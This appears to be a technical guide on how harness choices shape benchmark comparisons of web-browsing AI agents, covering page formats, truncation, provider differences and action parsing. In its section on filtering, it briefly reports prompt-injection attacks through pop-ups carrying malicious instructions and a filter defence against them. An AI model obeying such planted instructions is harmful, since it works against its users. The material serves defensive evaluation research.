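| Benchmark (runs per model) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1 Mini | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
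| MiniWoB (625) | 69.8 ± 1.8 | 63.8 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.9 | 64.6 ± 1.9 | 57.6 ± 2.0 | 56.6 ± 2.0 |
| WorkArena L1 (330) | 56.4 ± 2.7 | 45.5 ± 2.7 | 56.7 ± 2.7 | 43.3 ± 2.7 | 27.9 ± 2.5 | 27.0 ± 2.4 |
| WorkArena L2 (235) | 39.1 ± 3.2 | 8.5 ± 1.8 | 14.9 ± 2.3 | 7.2 ± 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.3 ± 0.7 |
| WebArena (812) | 36.2 ± 1.7 | 31.4 ± 1.6 | 28.6 ± 1.6 | 24.0 ± 1.5 | 18.4 ± 1.4 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |
| VisualWebArena (910) | 21.0 ± 1.3 | 26.7 ± 1.5 | not run | not run | not run | 16.9 ± 1.2 |
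| AssistantBench (181) | 5.2 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 6.9 ± 2.2 | 3.9 ± 1.0 | 2.8 ± 1.1 | 2.1 ± 1.0 |

WorkArena's tasks take place in business software from ServiceNow, where several of the researchers worked. Level 1 (L1) tasks are single operations, such as filtering a list or ordering an item, and L2 tasks combine several of these into a workflow. The most striking result is on L2, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 39.1% of the tasks (92 of 235) and GPT-4o completed 8.5% (20). A standard error is roughly how much a score might change by chance if the test used a different sample of similar tasks. The gap of almost 31 points is about eight times the combined standard error of the two scores, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that Claude may have done better because Anthropic had trained it specifically to use computers.

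On the other benchmarks, Claude had a much smaller lead or none. It tied with o1 Mini on L1 and lost to GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. AssistantBench did not clearly separate the top models. On L2, o1 Mini came second, not GPT-4o as the paper's introduction states.

The comparison on WorkArena L3, the hardest level, was not controlled, because the team ran only Claude on it. Claude solved one of the 235 tasks. To save money, the team took other models' results from Boisvert and colleagues, explaining that the agents were similar and that they strongly expected the score to stay the same. They also entered 0.0 for some weaker models that nobody had run. The o1 Mini checkpoint came out two months after that study, so its zero is presumably one of these. The zeros may still all be correct.

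Reusing old results also distorted the total costs. On the benchmarks the team ran with both models, Claude cost about $703 and GPT-4o cost $721. Claude's total was about a quarter higher than GPT-4o's, at $895, only because it includes $191.50 for L3, where the team did not run GPT-4o. These figures exclude VisualWebArena.

### What improved GPT-4o's score?

The earlier study had also tested GPT-4o, using an older checkpoint. On WebArena, GPT-4o scored 23.5% in that study and 31.4% in the later one. Its WorkArena L2 score more than doubled, from 3.8% to 8.5%. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues wrote that this "suggests that the reasoning capabilities of GPT-4o have greatly increased" through additional training. They also mentioned that the benchmarks were public, so OpenAI's newer training data might have included parts of them.

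Both explanations concern the model, but the harness had also changed. The team had added one setting, use_think_history, to the earlier configuration. It shows the model all the reasoning it has written so far in the run, which they expected would help the agent remember what had happened and make more consistent decisions. If they were right, some of the gain came from the harness.

The gain on WebArena is 7.9 points, or about 64 tasks, which is too large to put down to luck. But the team published results for only two of the four combinations of checkpoint and setting: the old checkpoint without the reasoning history and the new one with it. Running the new checkpoint without the history would have let them split the gain between the two changes, using the arithmetic in the previous section. That run would not have been expensive, since all 812 WebArena tasks cost $139 with Claude.

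The reasoning history may also have made some runs worse. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o had to order six laptops and tried to click on "6" in a menu that required a different command. The click failed, but at the next step GPT-4o read its own earlier reasoning, assumed the quantity was already six, and ordered one laptop. A single case can't show the setting's average effect, but it does show that the setting could hurt as well as help.

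### Newer models in the same setup

In August 2025 the contributor jaiswala submitted 21 results for newer models in GenericAgent to BrowserGym's leaderboard, in *new-results*. The published settings match those of the 2024 experiment, including the reasoning history. On WorkArena L2, GPT-5 completed 69.4% of the tasks (standard error 3.0), GPT-5 Mini 47.7% (3.3) and Claude Sonnet 4 40.4% (3.2). The best score by an OpenAI model rose from 14.9% (o1 Mini) to 69.4% within a year, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest models still solved almost none of the tasks, with GPT-5 Nano at 3.4% and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b at 2.6%.

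Other results in the batch are harder to compare. GPT-5 scored 79.1% on L1 and 11.5% on L3, and the submitter marked both results as outside the protocol because GPT-5 had twice the usual number of steps. On L1 it had 30 steps instead of 15, but the 2024 paper gives 30 as the normal limit. GPT-5's L1 score may therefore be comparable with the 2024 scores but not with Claude Sonnet 4's 63.3%, which comes from the same batch and presumably had the 15-step limit.

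On WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.6% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the submitter marked the run as following the protocol. With all 812 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. An error of 2.5 points implies a little under 400 tasks, so the run probably used only the 381 in the test split. In that case, some of the difference from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36.2% could come from the choice of tasks.

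BrowserGym asks submitters to describe the model and the format of its input and output. The leaderboard's result files also record whether the submitter tuned the agent to the benchmark, followed the protocol and considers the result reproducible. That is more than most leaderboards collect, but entries can still omit important details. The entry for GPT-5 does not give its reasoning setting, and those for the gpt-oss models do not name a provider. All 21 results, from five benchmarks, have the same study number and the same time to the second, so readers can't use the number to trace a result to a particular run.

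Lù and Reddy used BrowserGym and AgentLab for later models. On WebArena's 381 test tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 51.2% and the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B 41.5%. On WorkArena L2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 41.6%. GPT-5's 69.4% does not mean that it is far better than Gemini 3 Pro at office work, because Lù and Reddy used a different selection of 185 tasks and a token budget of 65,536, whereas jaiswala's runs limited the prompt to 40,000.

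The L2 tests may also have had a fault. Every model scored zero on the 57 of 185 tasks that involved reading a dashboard, even though Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.5% of the chart questions on L1. When models of very different strength all score exactly zero, the page format or the scoring is as likely a cause as the models. If the same share of GPT-5's tasks had been impossible, its score could not have exceeded 69.2%. Without the dashboard tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's score would be 60%. Breaking down the pilot results by task type would catch this kind of pattern before the full run.

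### What identical code does not fix

Kapoor and colleagues recorded what went wrong during HAL's 21,730 runs. Many of the problems occurred outside the harness, between the code and the model.

Providers accept different parameters for the same function. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, expects the reasoning setting in a different format from OpenAI's own interface, even for the same OpenAI model. Providers also drop parameters, as OpenAI did when it released o3 and o4-mini without support for an option that sets where a model stops writing. Many harnesses relied on this option, so their developers had to change the code before they could test the new models. In such cases, the older and newer models have run on slightly different code.

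The software that connects the harness to a model may not support a new model properly. LiteLLM decided whether a model could accept a reasoning setting by checking its name against a pattern that fit only OpenAI's "o" series, such as o3. GPT-5 did not fit the pattern, so nobody could set its reasoning through LiteLLM until the library was updated. An evaluator who had frozen the library at an earlier version could not have set it without breaking the freeze. A reasonable compromise is to update the library and then rerun one of the older models on a sample of tasks to check that the update has not changed its score.

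A harness can also support a model less well than it could. HAL's agents used the older of OpenAI's two interfaces, although Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the newer one can handle structured output better on some tasks. OpenAI's models may therefore have scored lower than they would have in the same harness with the newer interface.

The weights behind a model name can change without notice. On the day DeepSeek released an updated R1, the provider Together AI began serving the update under the old name. An evaluator who had run half of the tasks the day before and the rest afterward would have mixed results from two models in one score. For open-weight models, the surest protection is to download the weights and run them on one's own machines. For closed models, an evaluator can use dated model names, keep the test period short and repeat a few tasks at the end to check for changes.

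Numerical precision can vary even within a single run. Many providers quantize models, meaning they store the weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation. This can change a model's output. Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenRouter, under its default settings, could send one request to a 4-bit version of a model and the next to an 8-bit version without telling the user. The 2024 BrowserGym experiment ran both Llama models through OpenRouter, and the researchers noted that OpenRouter relied on different providers. Their Llama scores may therefore combine results from several versions of each model. Fixing the provider and the precision in advance avoids this problem.

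Spending limits can also cause an imbalance. Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month even for its highest tier of customers, and larger evaluations needed special approval. If one model's runs are delayed until approval while the others finish, that model may be tested on different versions of the websites.

On October 5, 2026, HAL announced that an error had doubled some models' reported costs. In HAL's logs, one record of a model's work can contain another, and the software had counted the same response in both. The error also doubled those models' token counts. HAL has not yet recalculated the figures, and the notice does not list the affected models.

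Only some of the costs were doubled, so even comparisons within one harness are uncertain. In SeeAct, GPT-5 reportedly cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 $246. If only the Claude figure is doubled, its true cost was $123, less than GPT-5's. HAL's costs also leave out the discounts that providers give for repeated prompt text. To catch such errors early, the evaluator can compare each model's logged cost in the pilot with the provider's bill.

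### A run specification to copy

The harness card from the previous section describes the software, while a run specification records one comparison. The evaluator should fill in as much of the specification as possible before the test and publish it with the results. The entries below are for an invented comparison of two models on WebArena.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Which model completes more WebArena tasks in GenericAgent? |
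| Harness | GenericAgent; link to the code, commit hash, all prompts and options |
| Reason for the choice | Settings from an earlier study; decision on March 2, before any test runs |
| Tuning | 4 settings × 2 models × 60 training tasks; highest average wins |
| Test tasks | All 381 tasks in the test split, with task numbers |
| Models | gpt-5-2025-08-07 and claude-sonnet-4-20250514 |
| Providers | OpenAI and Anthropic directly, no rerouting; for open weights, also the host and the number of bits |
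| Reasoning | Exact setting sent to each provider, and average reasoning tokens per task |
| Other model settings | Temperature (how much randomness the model's word choice has) and maximum reply length, or "provider's default" |
| Main budget | 30 steps for both models |
| Safety limits | 40,000 tokens per prompt, 60 minutes per task; share of runs that hit each limit |
| Attempts | 3 per task for each model, all of them in the score |
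| Schedule | March 16 to 20, alternating between models |
| Software | Versions of BrowserGym, AgentLab, the browser, the operating system and the library that connects to the models |
| Pilot | 30 training tasks per model; results by task type; errors and fixes |
| Checks for change | At the start and end: replay 10 recorded runs, and run 10 tasks afresh with each model |
| Logs | Prompts, replies, returned model names, tokens by type, errors, reason for stopping |
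| Cost | Total per model, date of the price list, difference from the provider's bill |
| Changes after the freeze | Date, reason, and confirmation that every model ran again |

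## What the model is shown: page text, screenshots and truncation

On a long page, the 40,000-token prompt limit in the run specification above determines how much of the page the model receives. Before applying this limit, the harness extracts the page's content, filters it and converts it to text. Any of these steps can remove an element the task depends on, or leave the page in a form that suits some models better than others.

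### From browser to prompt

BrowserGym records the DOM, the accessibility tree and the element identifiers, along with where each element is on the screen and how much of it is visible. The DOM and the tree hold different information. In an example from *TimeWarp* (2026), the HTML for a link on an old version of Wikipedia's home page includes the link's address, but the tree gives only its name and the labels "clickable" and "visible". A model needs the HTML to know where the link leads before clicking on it.

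The tree is popular because it is short. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that trees are about ten times shorter than the DOM overall. But the tree depends on labels written by a site's developers, and many commercial sites have incomplete labels. If the shop in the running-shoe task drew its size buttons as unlabeled pictures, the tree could list the buttons without their sizes, while a screenshot would show 8, 9 and 10.

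The next step is filtering. *Region4Web* (2026) points out that BrowserGym drops every wrapper element that has no properties of its own, so items that the page groups together end up in one flat list. On the shop's results page, a model might have to work out from the order of the lines which price belongs to which shoe. *Region4Web* keeps a wrapper if it has at least two branches with visible content, and adds the web address to any image or link that has no name. Some filters lose nothing, such as the one in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), which mainly removes text that the element directly above already contains word for word.

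Because of choices like these, the term "accessibility tree" does not fully describe what a model received. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) gives two versions of the tree for one shop-management page. The longer version marks the "All Store Views" button as opening a menu, while the shorter one lists it as a plain button.

A filter can make a task impossible. Kerboua and colleagues had a small language model pick out the relevant lines of each tree, partly to protect agents from pop-ups with malicious instructions. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the attacks succeeded 90.4% of the time without this protection and 1.0% with it. But the protected agent completed only 2.0% of its tasks, because the pop-up still covered the page and the filter had removed the button that would have closed it.

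Harnesses also differ in whether they show the model elements below the visible part of the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button that a text agent already has in its prompt. Scrolling uses steps, which leaves the screenshot agent fewer for the rest of the task under the same step limit.

### Cutting the page from the bottom

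Even a tree can be too long for a model. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues mention trees of over 100,000 tokens and HTML of over a million. *Weasel* (2026) cites a single tree of 180,000 tokens and attributes much of the length to repeated headers, sidebars and menus.

AgentLab handles this with a function that counts the tokens in the whole prompt and, if there are too many, shrinks parts of it in up to 20 rounds. The history of earlier steps can shrink from the first round. By default, the page text stays whole for the first ten rounds, and each later round cuts lines from the bottom. This keeps the instructions and the example of a correct reply, which a simple cut at the end of the prompt would remove. However, the model loses the bottom of the page, which in the shoe task could include the link to the next page of results. It still sees the menus at the top, which are the same on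 every page.

Kerboua and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of truncation by running GPT-4.1 in GenericAgent with prompt limits of 40,000 and 5,000 tokens. The lower limit removed 44% of the page text on WorkArena and 38% on WebArena. The model's success rate fell from 53.6% to 44.5% on 330 WorkArena L1 tasks and from 36.5% to 29.1% on 381 WebArena tasks.

Which lines a harness removes matters more than how many. When GPT-5 Mini chose the lines to keep, it removed 61% of the text on WorkArena, and GPT-4.1 still scored 53.2%. The score also depends on the filtering model's instructions. On 114 WebArena tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 39.5% when the filtering model (GPT-4.1 Mini in this test) was told only to find relevant lines, and 52.6% when the filtering model was also told to keep lines it was unsure about.

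Filtering doesn't affect all models equally. With full trees on WorkArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.7% and the open-weight Qwen3-235B scored 27.0%. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the filter, Claude fell to 52.7% and Qwen rose to 33.9%, so Claude's lead shrank from 29.7 points to 18.8. Kerboua and colleagues report that Claude's failures mostly occurred when the filter had kept too little for the model to understand the page.

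### Why one token limit keeps different amounts of page

Tokens are the pieces that a model's tokenizer splits text into. Different models use different tokenizers, as OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) explains, so the same page can be 50,000 tokens for model A and 62,500 for model B. If the harness cuts the text at 40,000 tokens for both models, A receives 80% of the page and B receives 64%.

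AgentLab's method can widen this gap because it cuts in large steps. The default shrink speed is 0.3. If each round removes 30% of the remaining text, A's page fits after one round, at 35,000 tokens. B's page is still too long after one round, at 43,750 tokens, and goes down to 30,625 after the next. A then receives 70% of the page and B only 49%. (This leaves out the rest of the prompt, which also counts toward the limit.)

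The simplest solution is to count every model's text with the same tokenizer, or to set the limit in characters, so that all models receive the same amount of a given page. AgentLab's counting function uses GPT-4's tokenizer unless the caller names another model, so the evaluator should check which model the agent passes to it. Token counts from the models' own tokenizers will still differ, so the limit has to leave some room in the smallest context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once).

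The history in the prompt can also cause more page text to be cut for some models than for others. If the prompt includes the model's earlier reasoning, as in the 2024 BrowserGym experiment, a model that writes at length leaves less room for the page. On WebArena, with the same 40,000-token limit, GenericAgent cut an average of 2% of the page text for GPT-4.1 and Claude, and 4% for Qwen. Differences in the tokenizers, the histories or the pages visited could each explain that gap.

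### Screenshots and image size

The main risk with screenshots is losing detail. If a provider halves an image's width and height before the model receives it, a label 12 pixels tall shrinks to 6 and may be unreadable. Another provider may not resize the same image. OpenAI's higher OSWorld-Verified score with full-resolution screenshots, mentioned earlier, suggests that resolution can affect scores considerably.

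AgentLab can set the level of image detail in requests to OpenAI to "low", "high" or "auto". The default, "auto", does not fix the level, so an evaluator should set it explicitly. The evaluator should also record the size of the images that each provider received and, where possible, their size after the provider's processing.

AgentLab also turns screenshots off automatically for models that can't process images. This prevents crashes, but a study labeled "tree plus screenshot" can then include some models that received only the tree.

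### Trees and HTML on 330 office tasks

In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested how much the page format changes a comparison between models. They ran 11 models, some at two reasoning settings, in AgentLab on the 330 tasks of WorkArena L1 (33 task types with ten variants each). Each run had a limit of 15 steps, and the models chose elements by their identifiers. The HTML included styling information about the page's layout, which the accessibility tree lacked. For GPT-5.1 at its high setting, the average input per step was 6,720 tokens with the tree, 56,653 with HTML and 7,446 with the tree plus a screenshot.

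These are the success rates in percent. For Gemini, the number in brackets is the thinking budget in tokens.

| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.1 (low) | 49.1 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (16,384) | 45.5 | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (128) | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.7 | 32.1 | no image input |
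| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7 | 38.8 | no image input |
| gpt-oss-120b (low) | 33.6 | 24.8 | no image input |
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4 | 27.6 | no image input |
| gpt-oss-20b (low) | 20.0 | 18.2 | no image input |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 33.2 | 26.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 22.7 | 25.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2 | 3.6 | no image input |
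| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 1.2 | no image input |

With both models at the high setting, GPT-5.1 leads gpt-oss-20b by 9.4 points when given trees (55.8 vs. 46.4) and by 45.7 points when given HTML (73.3 vs. 27.6). A reader who saw only the tree results might well choose the small open-weight model to save money, while one who saw only the HTML results would not consider it.

For gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the large thinking budget, even the order changes. With trees, gpt-oss-20b leads by 46.4 − 45.5 = 0.9 points, which is three tasks and effectively a tie. With HTML, it trails by 56.7 − 27.6 = 29.1 points. If trees are harness h1 and HTML is h2, the interaction as defined earlier is 0.9 − (−29.1) = 30 points, all from changing one setting.

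Enomoto and colleagues conclude that more capable models benefit from HTML and less capable ones do better with trees, using commercial and open-weight models as proxies for the two groups. This roughly fits the table, but gpt-oss-20b and Gemini were equally good with trees, so general capability on these tasks can't explain why HTML helped one and hurt the other. The ability to work with long inputs is a more plausible explanation, and the researchers suggest it is also why the commercial o3-mini lost 7.6 points with HTML. Truncation may have contributed too, because WorkArena's HTML can reach 500,000 tokens, more than several of these models accept.

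More thinking helped some models use the HTML. From the low thinking setting to the high one, the gain from HTML grew from 8.8 points to 17.5 for GPT-5.1 and from 6.0 to 11.2 for Gemini. HTML hurt gpt-oss-20b, and the loss grew from 1.8 points to 18.8 because the high setting improved its results a lot with trees but only slightly with HTML.

Screenshots had smaller effects, adding between 1.2 and 6.7 points for the commercial models that accept images and between −0.2 and 2.1 for the Qwen models. The experiment tested screenshots only alongside the tree, so it can't show how the models would rank with screenshots alone.

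### Did the text format cause the difference?

The trees in the main experiment used indentation to show which elements contained others, whereas the HTML used tags, as in XML. A model might perform better with one style, so Enomoto and colleagues tested four of the models on trees and HTML in both styles.

The direction of the effect stayed the same, but its size changed. When both formats used tags, GPT-5.1 scored 60.0% with trees, so its gain from HTML was 13.3 points instead of 17.5. When both used indentation, Gemini's gain was only 2.7 points instead of 11.2. Indentation also hurt gpt-oss-20b, whose HTML score fell from 27.6% to 14.8%.

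Both comparisons between models hold under this control. With tags throughout, GPT-5.1 leads gpt-oss-20b by 11.8 points on trees and 45.7 on HTML. With indentation throughout, gpt-oss-20b leads Gemini by 0.9 points on trees and trails by 33.4 on HTML. Still, an evaluator who reports only "HTML" omits a detail that changes one of these models' scores by more than 12 points.

### Which tasks and which errors

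The format mattered most for particular types of task. With HTML, GPT-5.1 (high) gained 8.8 points of its overall score from filtering lists, equal to about 29 of the 60 filtering tasks, and 6.7 points from sorting them. On forms, it lost 1.8 points. The biggest loss for gpt-oss-20b came from ordering items in a catalog, at 11.2 points, or about 37 of 90 tasks. A benchmark with more catalog orders and fewer lists would therefore make HTML look worse. (The published breakdown has an error for the two Qwen Thinking models. The losses listed for the larger one add up to more points than it scored with trees.)

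Enomoto and colleagues also counted grounding errors (actions the browser rejected) for GPT-5.1 and Gemini at both settings and for gpt-oss-20b at the high setting. They sorted the errors by message and excluded network failures and timeouts. Switching from trees to HTML reduced the total for GPT-5.1 and Gemini but increased it for gpt-oss-20b.

Two types of error changed most clearly. The first is naming an element that does not exist. With HTML, these errors rose sharply for gpt-oss-20b and for Gemini with the small thinking budget, but hardly at all for GPT-5.1. Gemini's larger budget kept them low. The models that struggled apparently invented identifiers when they had to search a much longer text.

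Clicks that landed on an overlapping element, such as an open menu covering a button, became rarer for every model. The HTML contained z-index values, which determine which element lies on top. The researchers suspect that stronger models used these values to avoid covered buttons, but they did not test this by removing them. The count also excludes clicks that worked but hit the wrong element, such as size 8 instead of size 9, because the browser reports no error for them.

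### How many earlier pages to include

A harness can show the model earlier pages as well as the current one. Enomoto and colleagues tested this with pages represented as trees, using nine model configurations: GPT-5.1, Gemini and both gpt-oss models at two settings each, and o3-mini at one. They compared showing no earlier pages, the last four, and the last nine. They also tested a version that showed the model only the changes between the last nine pages.

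Showing models earlier pages nearly always helped, but the gains varied widely. With the last four pages, Gemini with the small budget (128) rose from 28.5% to 39.4%, GPT-5.1 (high) from 55.8% to 58.8%, and gpt-oss-20b (high) only from 46.4% to 46.7%. Gemini (128) also moved from 5.1 points behind gpt-oss-120b (low) without earlier pages to 1.8 points ahead with four. Either gap could be due to chance, but history length belongs among the settings to fix and report.

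Models that repeated their previous action less often succeeded more often, and adding history tended to reduce the repetition. This suggests that earlier pages help a model keep track of what it has already done. Showing only the changes added far fewer tokens than showing full pages. For GPT-5.1 (high), nine full pages raised the average input from 6,720 tokens to 39,011, while nine sets of changes raised it to 13,670. GPT-5.1 scored 58.8% either way. o3-mini did better with the changes (46.1%) than with full pages (43.3%), but Gemini (128) did better with full pages (39.4%) than with the changes (33.3%).

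All of these results come from short tasks on one business platform, where models chose elements by identifier. They show that evaluators need to test a format before treating it as neutral, but not which format is best on a shopping site or for an agent that clicks at screen coordinates.

### When reading HTML is part of the ability

Whether gpt-oss-20b's poor HTML score should count against it depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a company wants to know which model works best in its browsing software, and that software sends the model HTML, then skill at reading long HTML is part of the ability being measured.

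Long HTML is mostly a confound when testing whether one model is better than another at office work in a browser, because the tasks do not require it. People sort lists and order laptops without looking at a page's source code, and gpt-oss-20b can do many of the same tasks when given a shorter form of the page.

Trees are not a neutral baseline either. GPT-5.1's gain on filtering tasks suggests that the trees left out useful information or made it hard to find. If so, its tree score understates what it can do. Switching from trees to HTML adds information but makes it harder to read, and a single score for each format doesn't separate the two effects.

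Results for individual tasks can help show whether a model failed because information was missing or because of the input's length or format. If it repeatedly fails a task with the accessibility tree but passes with HTML, the tree probably lacks something the task requires. If the reverse happens, the tree contained enough information, and the HTML's length or format is the more likely problem. Each format needs more than one run, since a model can pass or fail the same task by luck.

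### One format, the best format or several

The usual solution is to give every model the same format. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers desktop, mobile and web tasks, uses screenshots for its main results because they are available everywhere and don't rely on clean labels. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) uses trees because they are reproducible, cheap and work with the widest range of models. It rules out full HTML because it would fill many models' context windows and make the models harder to compare. *ComponentBench*, by contrast, tests models with several page formats.

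*It's a TRAP!* also tests adding screenshots, but with only one model. On a calendar site, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 tasks with trees and 9 of 105 with trees and screenshots, a difference that could easily be chance. Even clear evidence that screenshots made no difference to Gemini would not have shown that the choice was fair to other models, because screenshots could help one and hurt another.

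An evaluator can also choose the best format for each model. Using the text formats in the main table, the two comparisons would come out as follows, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Both with trees | Both with HTML | Each with its better format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) minus gpt-oss-20b (high) | +9.4 | +45.7 | +26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (16,384) minus gpt-oss-20b (high) | −0.9 | +29.1 | +10.3 |

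The last column is useful because it shows how good each model is when somebody has set it up properly. But it no longer compares models in one configuration, and it hides a difference in cost, since HTML took over eight times as many input tokens as trees for GPT-5.1. It also slightly overstates how good every model here is, because the formats were chosen on the same tasks that produced the scores instead of on separate tuning tasks.

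Reporting results in several formats for every model gives readers the most information, but it requires extra runs and doesn't produce a single ranking. Evaluators may also be tempted to emphasize whichever format gives the most interesting result, so they should name the main one in advance. To support a general claim about models, money is better spent on testing all of them in two formats, such as trees and HTML or trees and screenshots, than on adding more tasks in one format.

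### Checks on what each model received

The evaluator can start with a few tuning tasks and look for the element each one requires in the prompt sent to the model. In the shoe task, the size 9 checkbox should appear with a label that identifies it. AgentLab saves the processed page text in its traces, but a prompt limit can cut more text afterward, so the check has to use the prompt itself.

In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) developed a systematic version of this check for filters that select parts of the HTML. They collected successful runs by three models and had each model list the parts of the page it relied on. Then they deleted those parts and let the agent continue. If the agent failed twice, they searched for a minimal deletion that still led to an error. On WorkArena L1, this produced 59 sets of necessary page parts. Of these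 sets, 80% contained only one part, so losing a single part can be enough to make a run fail.

A filter's coverage is the share of these sets that it keeps intact. Coverage correlated strongly with the success rate of agents that used the filter, even after the researchers accounted for how much text each filter kept. Once the sets existed, checking all the filters took 48 minutes of computing time, compared with 232 hours for running an agent with them. The method doesn't work for screenshots or summaries, and it can miss elements that are needed only on routes to the goal that weren't tried.

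A filter also needs checking on each new benchmark. Deleting every "value" attribute, which can hold the contents of a form field, damaged 13 of the 59 sets on WorkArena but only 3 of the 42 on WebLinx, where models predict single steps from recorded browsing sessions. Deleting the visible text damaged 18 sets on WorkArena and 25 on WebLinx.

The harness should also log how often it cuts the page for each model. Useful figures are the share of steps with a cut, the share of text removed, and the success rate on tasks with and without cuts. If the harness cut 3% of one model's pages and 20% of another's, the evaluator should raise the limit or change how the harness counts tokens, then rerun both models.

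To estimate how many failures came from missing information, the evaluator can rerun a sample of failed tasks with fuller observations, such as a higher token limit, the unfiltered tree or an added screenshot. The same tasks also need a second run with the original observations, because some will pass on a second try by luck. Suppose a model failed 100 tasks, then passes 20 of them with the fuller page and 12 with the original one. Only the difference, about 8 tasks, is evidence that missing information was the problem. The recovered tasks should not count toward the main score, because the tasks the model originally passed were not rerun, and some of those might have failed.

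## How the model's output becomes a browser action

After reading the page, the model replies with text, which the harness turns into a click or a keystroke. In the running-shoe task, the reply might be two sentences of reasoning followed by click("169"), where 169 is the identifier of the size 9 checkbox. The harness's rules for reading replies affect some models' scores more than others'.

### From a reply to a click

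The harness first finds the command in the model's reply and checks that the action is permitted and has the right arguments. It then converts the arguments into a form the browser can use, for example by scaling coordinates to the screen size. For a command to click element 169, the browser software looks for that element on the current page and tries to click it if it exists.

In BrowserGym, a function called the action mapping converts the model's command into Python code that controls the browser. Evaluators can write their own mapping, such as one that accepts commands in JSON. The default mapping accepts a set of short commands, including click("169") and mouse_click(x=121, y=197). According to Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, the component that converts these commands also generates their description for the prompt, which helps keep the instructions and the parser consistent.

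Without a mapping, BrowserGym runs whatever Python code the model writes. This gives the model more options, but the code may be unsafe, and the model often needs to know the page's HTML to write it. Writing code may also lower scores. In preliminary tests for *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, GPT-5 completed 50.0% of 102 tasks in BrowserGym with a list of 15 actions, and 19.6% in a version labeled "BrowserGym Code". Judging by the label, GPT-5 probably wrote code in the second version, though the two may have differed in other ways.

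The effect of an error depends on where it occurs. If GenericAgent cannot parse a reply, it prompts the model again, up to four attempts in total. If all four fail, the whole task counts as failed, however close the model was to finishing. If the reply can be parsed but an error occurs later, in the mapping or the browser, the model loses only one step, and the run continues with BrowserGym's error message in the next observation.

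### Four ways a click can fail

| Failure | Example from the shoe task | Error message | Where the fault usually lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | "I will tick size 9", with no command | From the parser | Both: the model broke the format, but the harness set the format and its strictness |
| Missing target | click("961") on a page with no element 961 | From the browser | The model, unless the page changed after the harness described it |
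| Correct target that the browser cannot operate | A click on the size 9 box while a pop-up covers it | From the browser | Both: the harness may lack a suitable action, or the model may have left the pop-up open |
| Well-executed wrong choice | A click on size 8 | None | The model, unless the harness hid the label or converted the position wrongly |

Whether a model names a target that isn't on the page can also depend on the page format. In experiments by Enomoto and colleagues, long HTML led some models to invent identifiers.

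The harness alone can cause the third type. *ComponentBench* includes tasks that require dragging a card across a project board. Browser-Use acts on page elements through the DOM and cannot reproduce a real mouse drag on some of these boards, so a model can identify the right card to move and still fail. GPT-5.4 completed 70% of the drag-and-drop tasks with the accessibility tree and 55% in Browser-Use.

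Some format errors look like wrong choices. *WebFovea* (2026), a study of a web agent that works from screenshots, describes a run on a statistics website in which the model added a stray marker from its chat format to the text for a filter box. The command was valid, so the harness typed the marker into the box with the rest of the text, and a log of parser errors would not show the mistake.

### What four attempts can and can't fix

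Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and each attempt at a command has the same chance p of being unreadable, independently of the others. With k attempts per step, a step fails only if all k are unreadable, which has probability p^k. The chance of getting through all 20 steps is therefore (1 − p^k)^20.

| Attempts per step | Runs that survive if 10% of attempts are invalid | Runs that survive if 30% are invalid | Gap in points |
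|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% | 0.1% | 12.1 |
| 2 | 81.8% | 15.2% | 66.6 |
| 3 | 98.0% | 57.8% | 40.2 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 85.0% | 14.8 |

With four attempts, a model that gets the format wrong 10% of the time loses almost no runs, while one that gets it wrong 30% of the time still loses about one in seven. The gap is largest with two attempts, when two models that always choose the right action could differ by 67 points because of formatting alone. The run specification should therefore include the retry limit.

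Real errors are not independent, because the cause of a mistake usually remains for the next attempt. A model trained on another format tends to repeat the same wrong syntax. In the *WebFovea* run above, the model identified the stray marker in its own reasoning but kept producing it until it had used all 40 steps. In *ComponentBench*, 55.8% of the classified failed runs ended in a loop of repeated actions.

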